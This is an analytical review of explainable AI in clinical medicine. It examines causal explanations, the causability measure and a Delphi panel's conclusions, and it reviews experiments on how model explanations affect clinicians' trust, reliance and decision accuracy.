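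Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues studied the problem again using data from 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so people can inspect every part of it. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

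This is good evidence that a readable model helps people find dangerous patterns. But the model showed only a negative weight for asthma. People who knew how hospitals worked explained the weight by intensive care, and they looked for an explanation because the weight surprised them. They might not have noticed a misleading weight that matched their expectations.

The repair also depends on outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as irrelevant, which they don't believe. Redrawing it requires a positive value, which the data provide little basis for choosing because so few asthma patients went without intensive treatment. If many asthma patients also had chronic lung disease on record, the lung disease term could preserve part of the original pattern. Caruana and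 colleagues also warn that it is tempting to read such a model causally, and that adding or removing one feature can change the curves of the others.

The asthma rule and the reversed effect of age in the kidney simulation are both surprising negative associations that correctly describe the data, but doctors would use the predictions differently. A model that helps diagnose patients already in hospital can safely use the age pattern, as long as the same sorts of people keep being admitted. The pneumonia model was supposed to help decide who got the treatment that had produced the asthma pattern. An explanation of the model's output would look the same in both cases, so a user has to know the model's purpose to tell which association is dangerous.

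### Causability

Causability is distinct from causality. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, define it as the extent to which an explanation gives an expert a specified level of causal understanding effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction. They modeled the term on usability. They treat causability as a property of a person and explainability as a property of a system.

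The definition is hard to meet if the understanding has to be correct. Holzinger and colleagues say that measuring the causability of a machine's explanation requires either a causal model, which most machine-learning algorithms lack, or a way to translate between the algorithm and the expert's causal model.

The questionnaire that followed, the System Causability Scale, is less demanding. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) presents it as ten statements that users rate from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. Most of the statements are about things such as whether the user received the explanation in time, understood it without help and could change its level of detail. Only two mention causes, one about whether the data included the relevant known causal factors and the other about whether the explanations helped the user understand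 causality.

For example, one doctor gave the Framingham tool for heart disease risk a score of 0.86, with the maximum of 5 for understanding causality. But the tool is a conventional prediction model, and one of its inputs is whether the patient takes medicine for high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe that medicine to people whose blood pressure was already a concern, so its weight in the model can mislead in the same way as the weight for insulin. The doctor may have understood the causes of heart disease very well, but probably from medical training, and the questionnaire cannot separate that knowledge from what the tool provided.

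The 2019 paper also describes causability more broadly, as covering measurements of the quality of explanations, and Holzinger (2021) repeats that description in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*. An explanation could rate well on quality without containing any information about causes. The scale may be useful for comparing displays, but a high score can't establish that an explanation is causal in the panel's sense. If the model has learned only associations, a user who strongly agrees that its explanation clarified the causes may have misread it.

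## Whether causality is critical whenever it can be achieved

Kyrimi and colleagues listed "causal" as a desirable attribute, but wrote in their discussion that causality should count as critical when it is possible. They reached this conclusion in a couple of sentences. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Only 72% of the panel scored "causal" 5 to 7, and an essential attribute needs 80%.
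2. Participants, developers above all, commented that causal explanations are often infeasible, especially for models that are not causal.
3. So infeasibility held the score down, not a low opinion of causal information.
4. An attribute that only infeasibility keeps from being essential is essential wherever it is feasible.

Therefore causality is critical whenever it can be achieved.

### From a comment to a requirement

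The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the comments to the score, because the study does not report how the commenters scored the attribute. A developer who wrote that causal explanations are hard to build may still have given them a 6, in which case the difficulty didn't lower the score. The argument holds only if at least three of the nine low scorers were put off by infeasibility alone, and we don't know whether they were.

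Participants also said that the importance of causal explanations depends on the context, the purpose and the user. If that was why they gave low scores, making causal explanations easier to build wouldn't raise them, because someone who thinks a triage nurse has no use for causes would still think so. The scores show little sign that feasibility had a separate effect, though one might expect it to, because Kyrimi and colleagues gave context as a reason for six attributes but feasibility for only three of them (causal, contrastive and counterfactual). Those three got 67 high scores out of a possible 96, and the other three (interactive, selected and time aware) got 69 or 70. The comparison is rough because the attributes differ, but a strong effect should have produced a bigger gap.

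The same argument would make counterfactual explanations critical for almost every clinical model, since they are almost always feasible, even though a third of the panel scored them 4 or lower. Kyrimi and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They could answer that developers complained mainly about causal explanations, and that counterfactuals scored low for other reasons. But if context was enough to keep counterfactuals at 66%, it may also have been enough to keep causal explanations at 72%.

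The study ended with the second round, so the panel never voted on the conclusion. This is a problem only if people cite the conclusion as expert consensus. Researchers are entitled to interpret their results, and the study's table still lists "causal" as desirable.

Some of the researchers behind the Delphi study also build causal models. Four of them wrote a 2020 paper on a causal network for trauma patients. People who build such models may be quick to call them achievable, but they also know better than most what is achievable. Their interest is a good reason to check the argument, but not to reject it.

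The final step, from feasible to essential, is sound if "feasible" means effortless and accurate. In practice, a feasible causal explanation can take anywhere from an afternoon to a decade of research and still be wrong, so it may not be worth the effort even when causality is desirable.

### A question for the next panel

A future survey could test whether causality scored lower because participants thought it infeasible. It could ask: "Suppose the system could tell you, correctly and at no extra cost, what is causing the patient's condition and what each treatment would change. How important would this be?" Participants would answer separately for several tasks, such as choosing a treatment, deciding whom to see first and looking for faults in the model. They would also answer the ordinary question, without this supposition, and rate how feasible they think such explanations are.

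If infeasibility was the reason, scores should be higher on the new question than on the ordinary one, mainly among people who consider causal explanations infeasible. If scores are high for choosing a treatment and low for deciding whom to see first, context explains them better than infeasibility does. The survey should include the same questions about contrastive and counterfactual explanations for comparison.

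A panel of 32 might be too small to distinguish a real change in opinion from chance. "Causal" would become essential if three people raised their ratings, but at least six would have to change theirs, all upward, for chance to be an unlikely explanation (about 3%).

### What "achievable" can mean

Information about what causes the model's output is the easiest causal information to get. It can be obtained for nearly every model, but it adds little to faithfulness. The developers who complained about feasibility presumably meant causes of the illness.

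A causal explanation can describe either the effect of a single treatment on the patient's outcome or how the disease, its causes and its symptoms affect one another, which is much harder.

### The effect of one treatment

An ordinary prediction model estimates what will happen to a patient who gets whatever care such patients usually got. Prediction under intervention estimates what would happen if the patient got a specified treatment. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a patient's risk of a particular kind of failure f under treatment a as

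risk = P(Yᶠ(a) = 1 | W = w)

Here w stands for what doctors know about the patient before treatment, and Yᶠ(a) is 1 if failure f would happen under treatment a. A doctor could then tell a patient, to use invented figures, that surgery has an 8% risk of infection and a 10% risk that the disease returns, while a drug has risks of 1% and 25%. Such estimates would also provide the trade-offs that the panel's "evaluative" attribute requires.

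Estimating such risks from records depends on three standard conditions, which *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) sets out. Applied to oxygen on the ward, they are:

- Consistency: the treatment is well defined. "On oxygen" is too vague if it covers both a trickle through a nasal tube and a high flow through a tight mask.
- Positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of getting each option.
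- Ignorability: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. This fails if doctors choose oxygen because of a lung problem that the records leave out.

A shortage of comparable patients is visible in the records. In the invented ward of 1,000 patients in the previous section, only 20 of those with a severe lung problem went without oxygen. Of these 20, 12 deteriorated, so the 95% Wilson interval for their risk runs from 39% to 78%. If every patient with a severe lung problem had received oxygen, any estimate of their risk without it would have been pure extrapolation. However, we can't tell from the records whether they include every reason behind the doctors' choices.

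Data scarcity limits a real model of liver cancer treatment. *Bridging the gap between hepatocellular carcinoma management guidelines and personalised medicine*, a 2025 study, considers a 40-year-old with a tumor under 2 cm and no cirrhosis. Doctors would normally remove the tumor, so the data contain hardly any such patients who received only supportive care, and the model probably can't estimate the outcome of that option. For ten selected patients, it could estimate survival under a different treatment and waiting time, and it estimated that three would have lived longer and seven less long. Nobody can check these estimates directly because each patient had only one treatment.

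Repeated visits create another difficulty, because a model can count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose a patient's risk of a heart attack is 20% and a blood pressure drug cuts it by a quarter, to 15%. A year later the patient's pressure has fallen, so a model that uses blood pressure already gives 15%. If it also cuts the risk by a quarter because the patient takes the drug, it gives about 11%.

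*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a model that treated blood pressure drugs as a separate adjustment gave inconsistent risks over time. A second model fixed this and ranked patients by risk no less accurately. A third could handle several treatments by letting each act through the risk factors it changes, but its predictions were less well calibrated, with an average gap of about half a percentage point between predicted and observed risk. A two-part version cut this gap to a tenth of a point.

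So a model can be causally consistent without losing much accuracy. The approach still assumes that the causal structure is known. Good calibration can't confirm that structure, because it only compares predictions with patients' outcomes under the care they actually received.

Even when all of this works, it gives only the effects of the treatments under study, so Carriero and colleagues' warning still applies to the model's other variables.

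### A causal model of the illness

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables whose arrows point to it, its "parents", and multiplying these gives the probability of any combination:

P(all variables) = product of P(variable | its parents)

The arrows may or may not represent causes. A network with an arrow from an infection to fever and one with the arrow reversed can fit the same records equally well, because

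P(infection) × P(fever | infection) = P(fever) × P(infection | fever)

The two networks make different predictions when a drug lowers the fever. The network in which infection causes fever predicts that the infection will remain, while the one in which fever causes infection predicts that infection will become less likely. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Causal Machine Learning*, using rain and slippery pavements. They note that a causal network needs stronger assumptions than an ordinary one, and that researchers often can't test these assumptions with the data they have.

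According to *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, exact answers about what would have happened to a particular patient require even more, namely a function describing how each variable arises from its causes. No amount of data, even from experiments, can fully reveal that function, so experts have to help design it, and no automatic check can confirm that they were right.

### A network for trauma patients

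*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) explains a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients. The network uses what staff can learn in the first ten minutes of hospital care. Two variables that staff have not observed by then lie between these findings and the prediction: how severe the tissue injury is and how well blood is supplying the tissues.

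The program builds an explanation in three levels:

1. It removes one finding at a time and recalculates the probability of coagulopathy. The more the probability changes, the more important the finding. The program keeps at least half of the findings and sorts them into those that support the prediction and those that don't.
2. It shows how the findings together changed the estimates for the two unobserved variables.
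3. It shows which findings pushed each of those estimates up or down.

One patient had an 11% probability of coagulopathy, compared with about 10% for an average trauma patient. The display showed this as a "14% increase", which a hurried reader could mistake for 14 percentage points. At the first level, the factors raising the risk were at least 500 ml of fluid before arrival, deep unconsciousness, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. A systolic blood pressure of 168, a lactate of 0.9 and the absence of a long bone fracture lowered it. At the second level, the patient had a 49% probability of severe tissue injury, more than three times the average, but a 95% probability of a normal blood supply to the tissues. A doctor can understand that combination much faster than seven separate findings.

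However, most of this explanation is not causal in the sense that matters for treatment. The first level measures how much each finding changes the network's estimate, and evidence in a network can change the estimates for causes as well as effects. Deep unconsciousness, for example, is a sign of a serious injury, but waking the patient would not help the blood to clot. The fluid is harder to interpret because it can dilute the substances that make blood clot, but ambulance crews also give more of it to patients who are bleeding heavily. A causal network could in principle estimate what would have happened with less fluid, but the program never makes that calculation. A causal model therefore provides a causal explanation only if someone uses it to answer a causal question.

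In a small test, 16 clinicians assessed ten real cases, first without the model and then with it. For half the cases they saw only the prediction, and for the other half they also saw the explanation. In 71% of the initial responses, the explanation contained at least half of the factors the clinician had named. That measure is generous because it does not penalize extra factors in the explanation.

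The explanation did not significantly change how much clinicians trusted the prediction. When patients did have coagulopathy, clinicians rated it as more likely with the explanation than with the prediction alone, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048, one of several tests). The explanation made no detectable difference for patients without coagulopathy. Clinicians planned the same actions before and after they saw the model's output. They liked the first level of the explanation but found the third too wordy.

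Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that the first steps in treating a trauma patient are fairly standard and that these clinicians were very experienced. The researchers also chose only cases that the model got right. The test is therefore weak evidence against causal explanations, particularly since the clinicians did not see what any treatment would do.

More recent projects have struggled to show that their networks are causal. *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling*, from 2025, uses probability trees, which can represent causal processes. But the branches of its two trees did not correspond to measurable stages in time, so it was hard to prove that one branch caused another. *Electronic medical record-based causal network modeling for acute myocardial infarction diagnosis*, from 2026, built a network for diagnosing heart attacks from emergency department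 records, with help from software that searches data for causal structure. Such software makes a network much easier to produce, but the accuracy of its results depends on its assumptions about what the records leave out.

Language models may make it even easier to draw the arrows in a causal diagram, but an arrow they propose needs the same evidence as one a doctor proposes. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of medical language models, calls their causal reasoning a matter of debate but reports that larger models can infer which of two variables causes the other.

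### Asking an old model a causal question

*Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) compares a causal method of diagnosis with the usual one, using a network that links risk factors to hundreds of diseases and diseases to symptoms. The usual method ranks diseases by how probable each is given the patient's symptoms and history, while the causal method ranks them by how well they would explain the symptoms.

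In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, so it may be a probable disease for this patient, but it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms. Angina is a better diagnosis. One of their measures, called expected disablement, captures this:

expected disablement = number of present symptoms expected to disappear if the disease were cured

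This example uses invented numbers and covers only the chest pain. The patient has a 60% probability of emphysema, which can't cause the pain in this model, and a 40% probability of angina. If the patient has angina, curing it would stop the pain 90% of the time. Emphysema therefore scores 0 and angina scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so angina moves to the top.

The researchers compared the two rankings with each other and with 44 doctors, using 1,671 written cases. Each doctor diagnosed at least 50 of the cases. A diagnosis counted as correct if the true disease was on the list, and the program's list was always the same length as the doctor's.

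| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| Ranking by causal explanation | 77.3% |

The causal method ranked the true disease higher than the other method did in about 25% of cases and lower in 2%. Its gain in accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points when just the top-ranked disease counted, but was larger for longer lists. Both methods used the same network, so the causal method required no new model of disease.

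The written cases probably favored the causal method. Doctors wrote each case to show a typical presentation of a particular disease, so the correct answer was nearly always a disease that caused the listed symptoms. The causal measures also favor diseases that explain many symptoms, and the researchers did not test how much of the gain came from that preference. All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, a company with a commercial interest in automated diagnosis, and disclosed this the following year (Richens, Lee and Johri (2021), in *Author Correction*).

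The result supports the view that causal information is valuable and sometimes easy to get from an existing network. It is only indirect evidence for the argument about explanations, because the experiment did not test whether showing doctors that information would help them, and most clinical prediction models are not causal networks.

### Decisions that need causes and decisions that don't

The best reason to require causal explanations is that treatment decisions depend on the effects of acting. A doctor considering whether to stop a drug needs to know what stopping it would do. The doctor can't learn that from a list of the features behind a risk score, even if the list is perfectly faithful to the model.

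Other decisions don't depend on causes in this way. A nurse with twelve patients and one free hour needs to know who is most likely to get worse, and an insulin prescription can help predict that even if insulin does no harm. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know what drives the model's output. But as the asthma rule in pneumonia shows, patients can be sorted without knowing causes only if the sorting doesn't change the care that produced the pattern the model learned.

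The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often does without causal explanations too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. London would rather have developers prove that a system is accurate for a specific task than make it explainable.

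This objection is strong against requiring a full causal model, but much weaker against requiring knowledge of treatment effects. A trial that shows lithium works is causal evidence, even if the mechanism remains unknown. Patients mostly need to know whether a treatment will help, and often don't need to know how it works.

London's examples also show why a wrong causal explanation can be worse than none. In the invented ward, patients on oxygen deteriorated much more often than the others, even though oxygen lowered their risk. A doctor told that oxygen is associated with deterioration might be cautious, but one told that oxygen causes it would have reason to stop a treatment that helps. "Whenever it can be achieved" should therefore mean whenever there is good evidence for the causal claim, not just whenever a program can produce one.

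### What counts as good evidence

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much evidence a causal claim needs. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who was later in the Delphi study's expert group, proposed that establishing a causal claim normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them. The reasoning is that a correlation alone might be due to chance, a common cause, or the supposed effect causing the supposed cause, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out.

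The thesis conflicts with the usual principles of evidence-based medicine, which give trials much more weight than reasoning about mechanisms. Aspirin and lithium look like counterexamples. Defenders can reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of how it works. But the weaker the requirement, the less a causal claim explains. Some critics accept a looser version in which either trials or evidence of a mechanism can be enough.

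An ordinary prediction model supplies only correlations, so its explanations fail the Russo–Williamson test without outside knowledge of a mechanism. A network whose arrows are learned only from hospital records has much the same problem. The theory behind radical mastectomy fails for the opposite reason, because surgeons had a mechanism in mind but had not shown that removing more tissue led to fewer recurrences. Russo and Williamson's thesis and London's argument lead to the same conclusion about that case.

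Researchers can sometimes get evidence about how a treatment works. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* separates the part of an effect that goes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of stroke from 10% to 6%, but would have lowered it only to 9% if it had not changed patients' blood pressure. Then three of the four percentage points come from lower blood pressure and one from something else. This breakdown is more informative than the total effect, but it depends on further assumptions about what influences blood pressure and stroke.

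Requiring a known mechanism is a sensible safeguard when a model finds a pattern in hospital records, because other explanations of the correlation have not been ruled out. Requiring one in addition to evidence from a well-conducted trial of a treatment seems excessive.

### A narrower requirement

A narrower version of Kyrimi and colleagues' conclusion is still defensible despite these objections. When people will use an explanation to choose a treatment or advise a patient, it should include any good evidence about the effects of the available actions, and how certain those effects are. Where no good evidence exists, it should state that the features used to make the prediction may not be causes.

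This doesn't require a causal model. The developers on the panel were right that nobody can extract treatment effects from a model that never learned them, but the information can come from elsewhere, such as a trial result shown next to an ordinary risk score. Applying an average result to one patient still takes judgment, since patients on a ward often differ from those in trials. Prediction under intervention may help with that where the data are good enough.

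The requirement follows from the essential attribute "informative", because an explanation for a treatment decision can't be informative without causal information. It would therefore stand whatever the reason for the panel's score of 72%, even if a later survey found that feasibility had no influence on the scores.

Developers could meet the minimum for the ward alarm immediately by adding a note on the screen next to oxygen's contribution of 1.2: "Sicker patients are more likely to be on oxygen. This does not mean that oxygen raises their risk."

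## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation could have every attribute on the panel's list without changing what any doctor does. For example, the warning beside the oxygen score could be true, clear and well placed and still have no effect on doctors' decisions. The panel's ratings show what 32 experts value in an explanation. Testing whether explanations with those attributes lead to better decisions requires experiments with clinicians.

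### Four outcomes that can move apart

Researchers who test explanations usually measure one or more of four outcomes:

- Satisfaction: whether users like the explanation and consider it useful.
- Trust: whether users believe the system will help them when they can't be sure of the answer.
- Appropriate reliance: whether users follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
- Decision accuracy: how often the final decision is correct.

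A questionnaire is enough to measure clinicians' satisfaction and trust. Measuring the accuracy of their decisions requires cases with known answers, and measuring whether they rely on the model appropriately also requires that the model get some of those cases wrong.

The outcomes can diverge. Suppose doctors make a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients, helped by a model that is right about 80 of them. Because there are only two options, a doctor who rejects a wrong output makes the correct decision.

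| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Trust (out of 10) | 5 | 7 |
| Right outputs followed | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The doctors prefer the explained version and trust it more, but they make six more mistakes with it. For a model that is right with probability p,

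change in accuracy = p × (change in share of right outputs followed) − (1 − p) × (change in share of wrong outputs followed)

Here the net change in accuracy is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6 percentage points. If the model had been right more than about 91% of the time, the same explanation would have raised overall accuracy, even though it makes doctors much worse at spotting the model's errors. As in Lee and Chew's study of counterfactuals, the result depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

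*Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for persuasive explanations that create unwarranted trust, even in incorrect advice.

### Two experiments from 2023

In a randomized experiment by Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with respiratory failure. They judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After two cases without help, they saw six with model predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

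The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps may have recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2.

The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but even the upper end of the interval is well below the 11.3 points lost with the biased model. Distinguishing a 2.3-point benefit from zero would require roughly 2,100 clinicians with the same design, and most experiments on explanations have far fewer than 457.

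A heat map marks an area of an X-ray without showing why it matters, so other explanations might do better. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested a list of important features instead. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctor had no help or saw other doctors' prescriptions, a dose suggested by an AI system, or that dose with the list of features.

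The suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what unaided doctors prescribed, compared with 85 ml an hour when the explanation was added. The average shift in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the explanation. Doctors took about as long per case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so perhaps many of them barely read it. Several said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

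Doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained suggestions more closely than the others. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that doctors' own reports may not be a reliable way to evaluate explanations. The Delphi ratings also call for caution, since experts may be no better at predicting which attributes would influence them.

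Ratings can also differ between similar studies. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes another sepsis experiment in which clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it came with feature explanations.

Sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure influence but not accuracy. Researchers can partly address this by including clearly unsafe recommendations. In the pilot for *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), a study with simulated sepsis patients, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing an AI's advice, and that some failed to stop unsafe recommendations.

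### Good advice that dermatologists ignored

Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists who received AI advice without explanations. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's answer and could move the slider. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not that it was wrong about exactly five of the images.

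Küper used two measures of appropriate reliance:

AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 139 / 1,384 = 10%

self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 487 / 569 = 86%

Ideally both would be close to 100%. A doctor who never changed an answer would score 0% and 100%, and these dermatologists were not far from that. Their accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%. If they had adopted every AI answer, their accuracy would have been 79%.

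The scoring exaggerates this slightly. A rating of a malignant lesion counted as correct only if the slider was above 60, so a dermatologist who moved it from 30 to 55 after correct advice was still marked wrong. But on average, dermatologists moved the slider only about a tenth of the way to the AI's answer, so the advice had little influence under any scoring method.

The dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. More trust would probably have helped in this experiment, because the AI was more accurate than they were, but it could have done harm with a less accurate AI. Right advice raised accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7, so if the dermatologists had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 70% of the time, its advice would have made their decisions worse.

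More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. Their initial accuracy on these images gave them little reason to do so, since it was 64.1% for those with more than five years' experience and 63.5% for the rest.

An explanation could have raised these dermatologists' accuracy by making them accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, or by helping them recognize which advice was right. The first effect is just greater trust, which a hospital might achieve more easily by publishing the AI's track record.

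### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

The clearest evidence for a benefit also comes from skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations based on the features that dermatologists use. The 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with AI alone, and finally with AI and explanations. Trust and confidence rose with the explanations, but diagnostic accuracy was not significantly higher than with AI alone. Because everyone saw the explanations last, some of the extra confidence may have come from practice.

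A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In this study, 76 dermatologists assessed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of image, was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI came with explanations than when it did not, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 36 images. A gain of this size could be worthwhile in a screening clinic, but 16 images are limited evidence that a clinic would see it.

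*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation. In the study, 623 laypeople tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023. For each layperson, the AI was right about ten images and wrong about two.

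The table shows how much the AI changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result but did the most harm when the AI was wrong. On these figures, they would beat a prediction without an explanation if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This estimate is rough because the overall differences between the kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the laypeople's improvement came from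 recognizing harmless moles.

For physicians, by contrast, the AI raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 26 percentage points with the prediction alone, but by only about 18 with a written explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. But the interval for the 8-point gap runs from 21 points worse with written explanations to 4 points better, so the gap could be due to chance.

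Wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. A simpler explanation, at least partly, is that the physicians had few correct diagnoses to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI was wrong in two or three of each physician's 12 cases. If the physicians were right at the same rate in those cases, each had on average about 0.3 correct diagnoses to lose. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Expertise therefore probably offers some protection against wrong advice, but the experiment is a poor measure of how much.

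Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge when their answers were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. Doctors who feel less sure when they are wrong are more likely to ask for a second opinion, a benefit that accuracy on a single answer doesn't capture. Among laypeople, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

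### What researchers have measured

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, started with more than 8,000 papers and identified 274 on healthcare applications. They excluded 84 of these because they did not include an evaluation with users and another 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation itself. Further exclusions left 82 user studies. According to the review, most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Only understanding corresponds to an attribute on the panel's list, "comprehensible". Trust and performance are effects that an explanation may have.

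The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* counts the studies that explicitly measured each outcome and reports what they found.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed or no effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Actionability | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
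| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two thirds of the studies in these counts reported better decision-making, a more favorable result than in the larger experiments. But a count gives a study of ten radiologists the same weight as one of 457 clinicians, and researchers are less likely to publish a small study that found no effect. The safety results are the most worrying, because explanations did harm in two of only six studies.

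Studies of understanding also often rely on self-assessment. The imaging review describes a study in which clinicians' actual understanding often differed from what they thought they had understood.

Many studies could not have detected a change in reliance. Brown and colleagues' comparison of attributions, counterfactuals and rules, for instance, included no wrong predictions. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025) found 11 studies that involved health professionals in developing explainable tools. Only four tested different explanation techniques, using surveys, interviews and focus groups.

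Smaller experiments that did include decisions have had modest results. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 23 health professionals used a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with covid-19. Adding SHAP scores and a chart of past patients to the tool's recommendation did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs found the AI and its explanations useful, but this support had little effect on their diagnoses.

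### Which attributes have a direct test

Most of these experiments compare an explanation with no explanation, so they can't show which attributes of the explanation mattered. A direct test would vary one attribute and measure the effect on clinicians' decisions. Only five of the 18 attributes have had a test close to this.

| Attribute | Group | Closest test | Support for its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
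| Domain aware | essential | Among 63 clinicians, a clinical explanation increased acceptance of advice more than SHAP scores did. Dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations in their own terms than with none. | Some, but acceptance is not accuracy, and no test compared the accuracy of clinical and nonclinical wording |
| Causal | desirable | Sixteen clinicians planned the same actions with and without an explanation from a causal network. | Little either way, because the explanation did not cover treatment effects |
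| Contrastive | desirable | Laypeople learned more, but decided no better while using the system. | Fits "desirable" |
| Counterfactual | desirable | Laypeople rejected mainly wrong outputs, but therapists rejected right and wrong ones alike. | Fits "desirable", from a very small study |
| Evaluative | desirable | One experiment with laypeople found no benefit and another found one. | Unclear |

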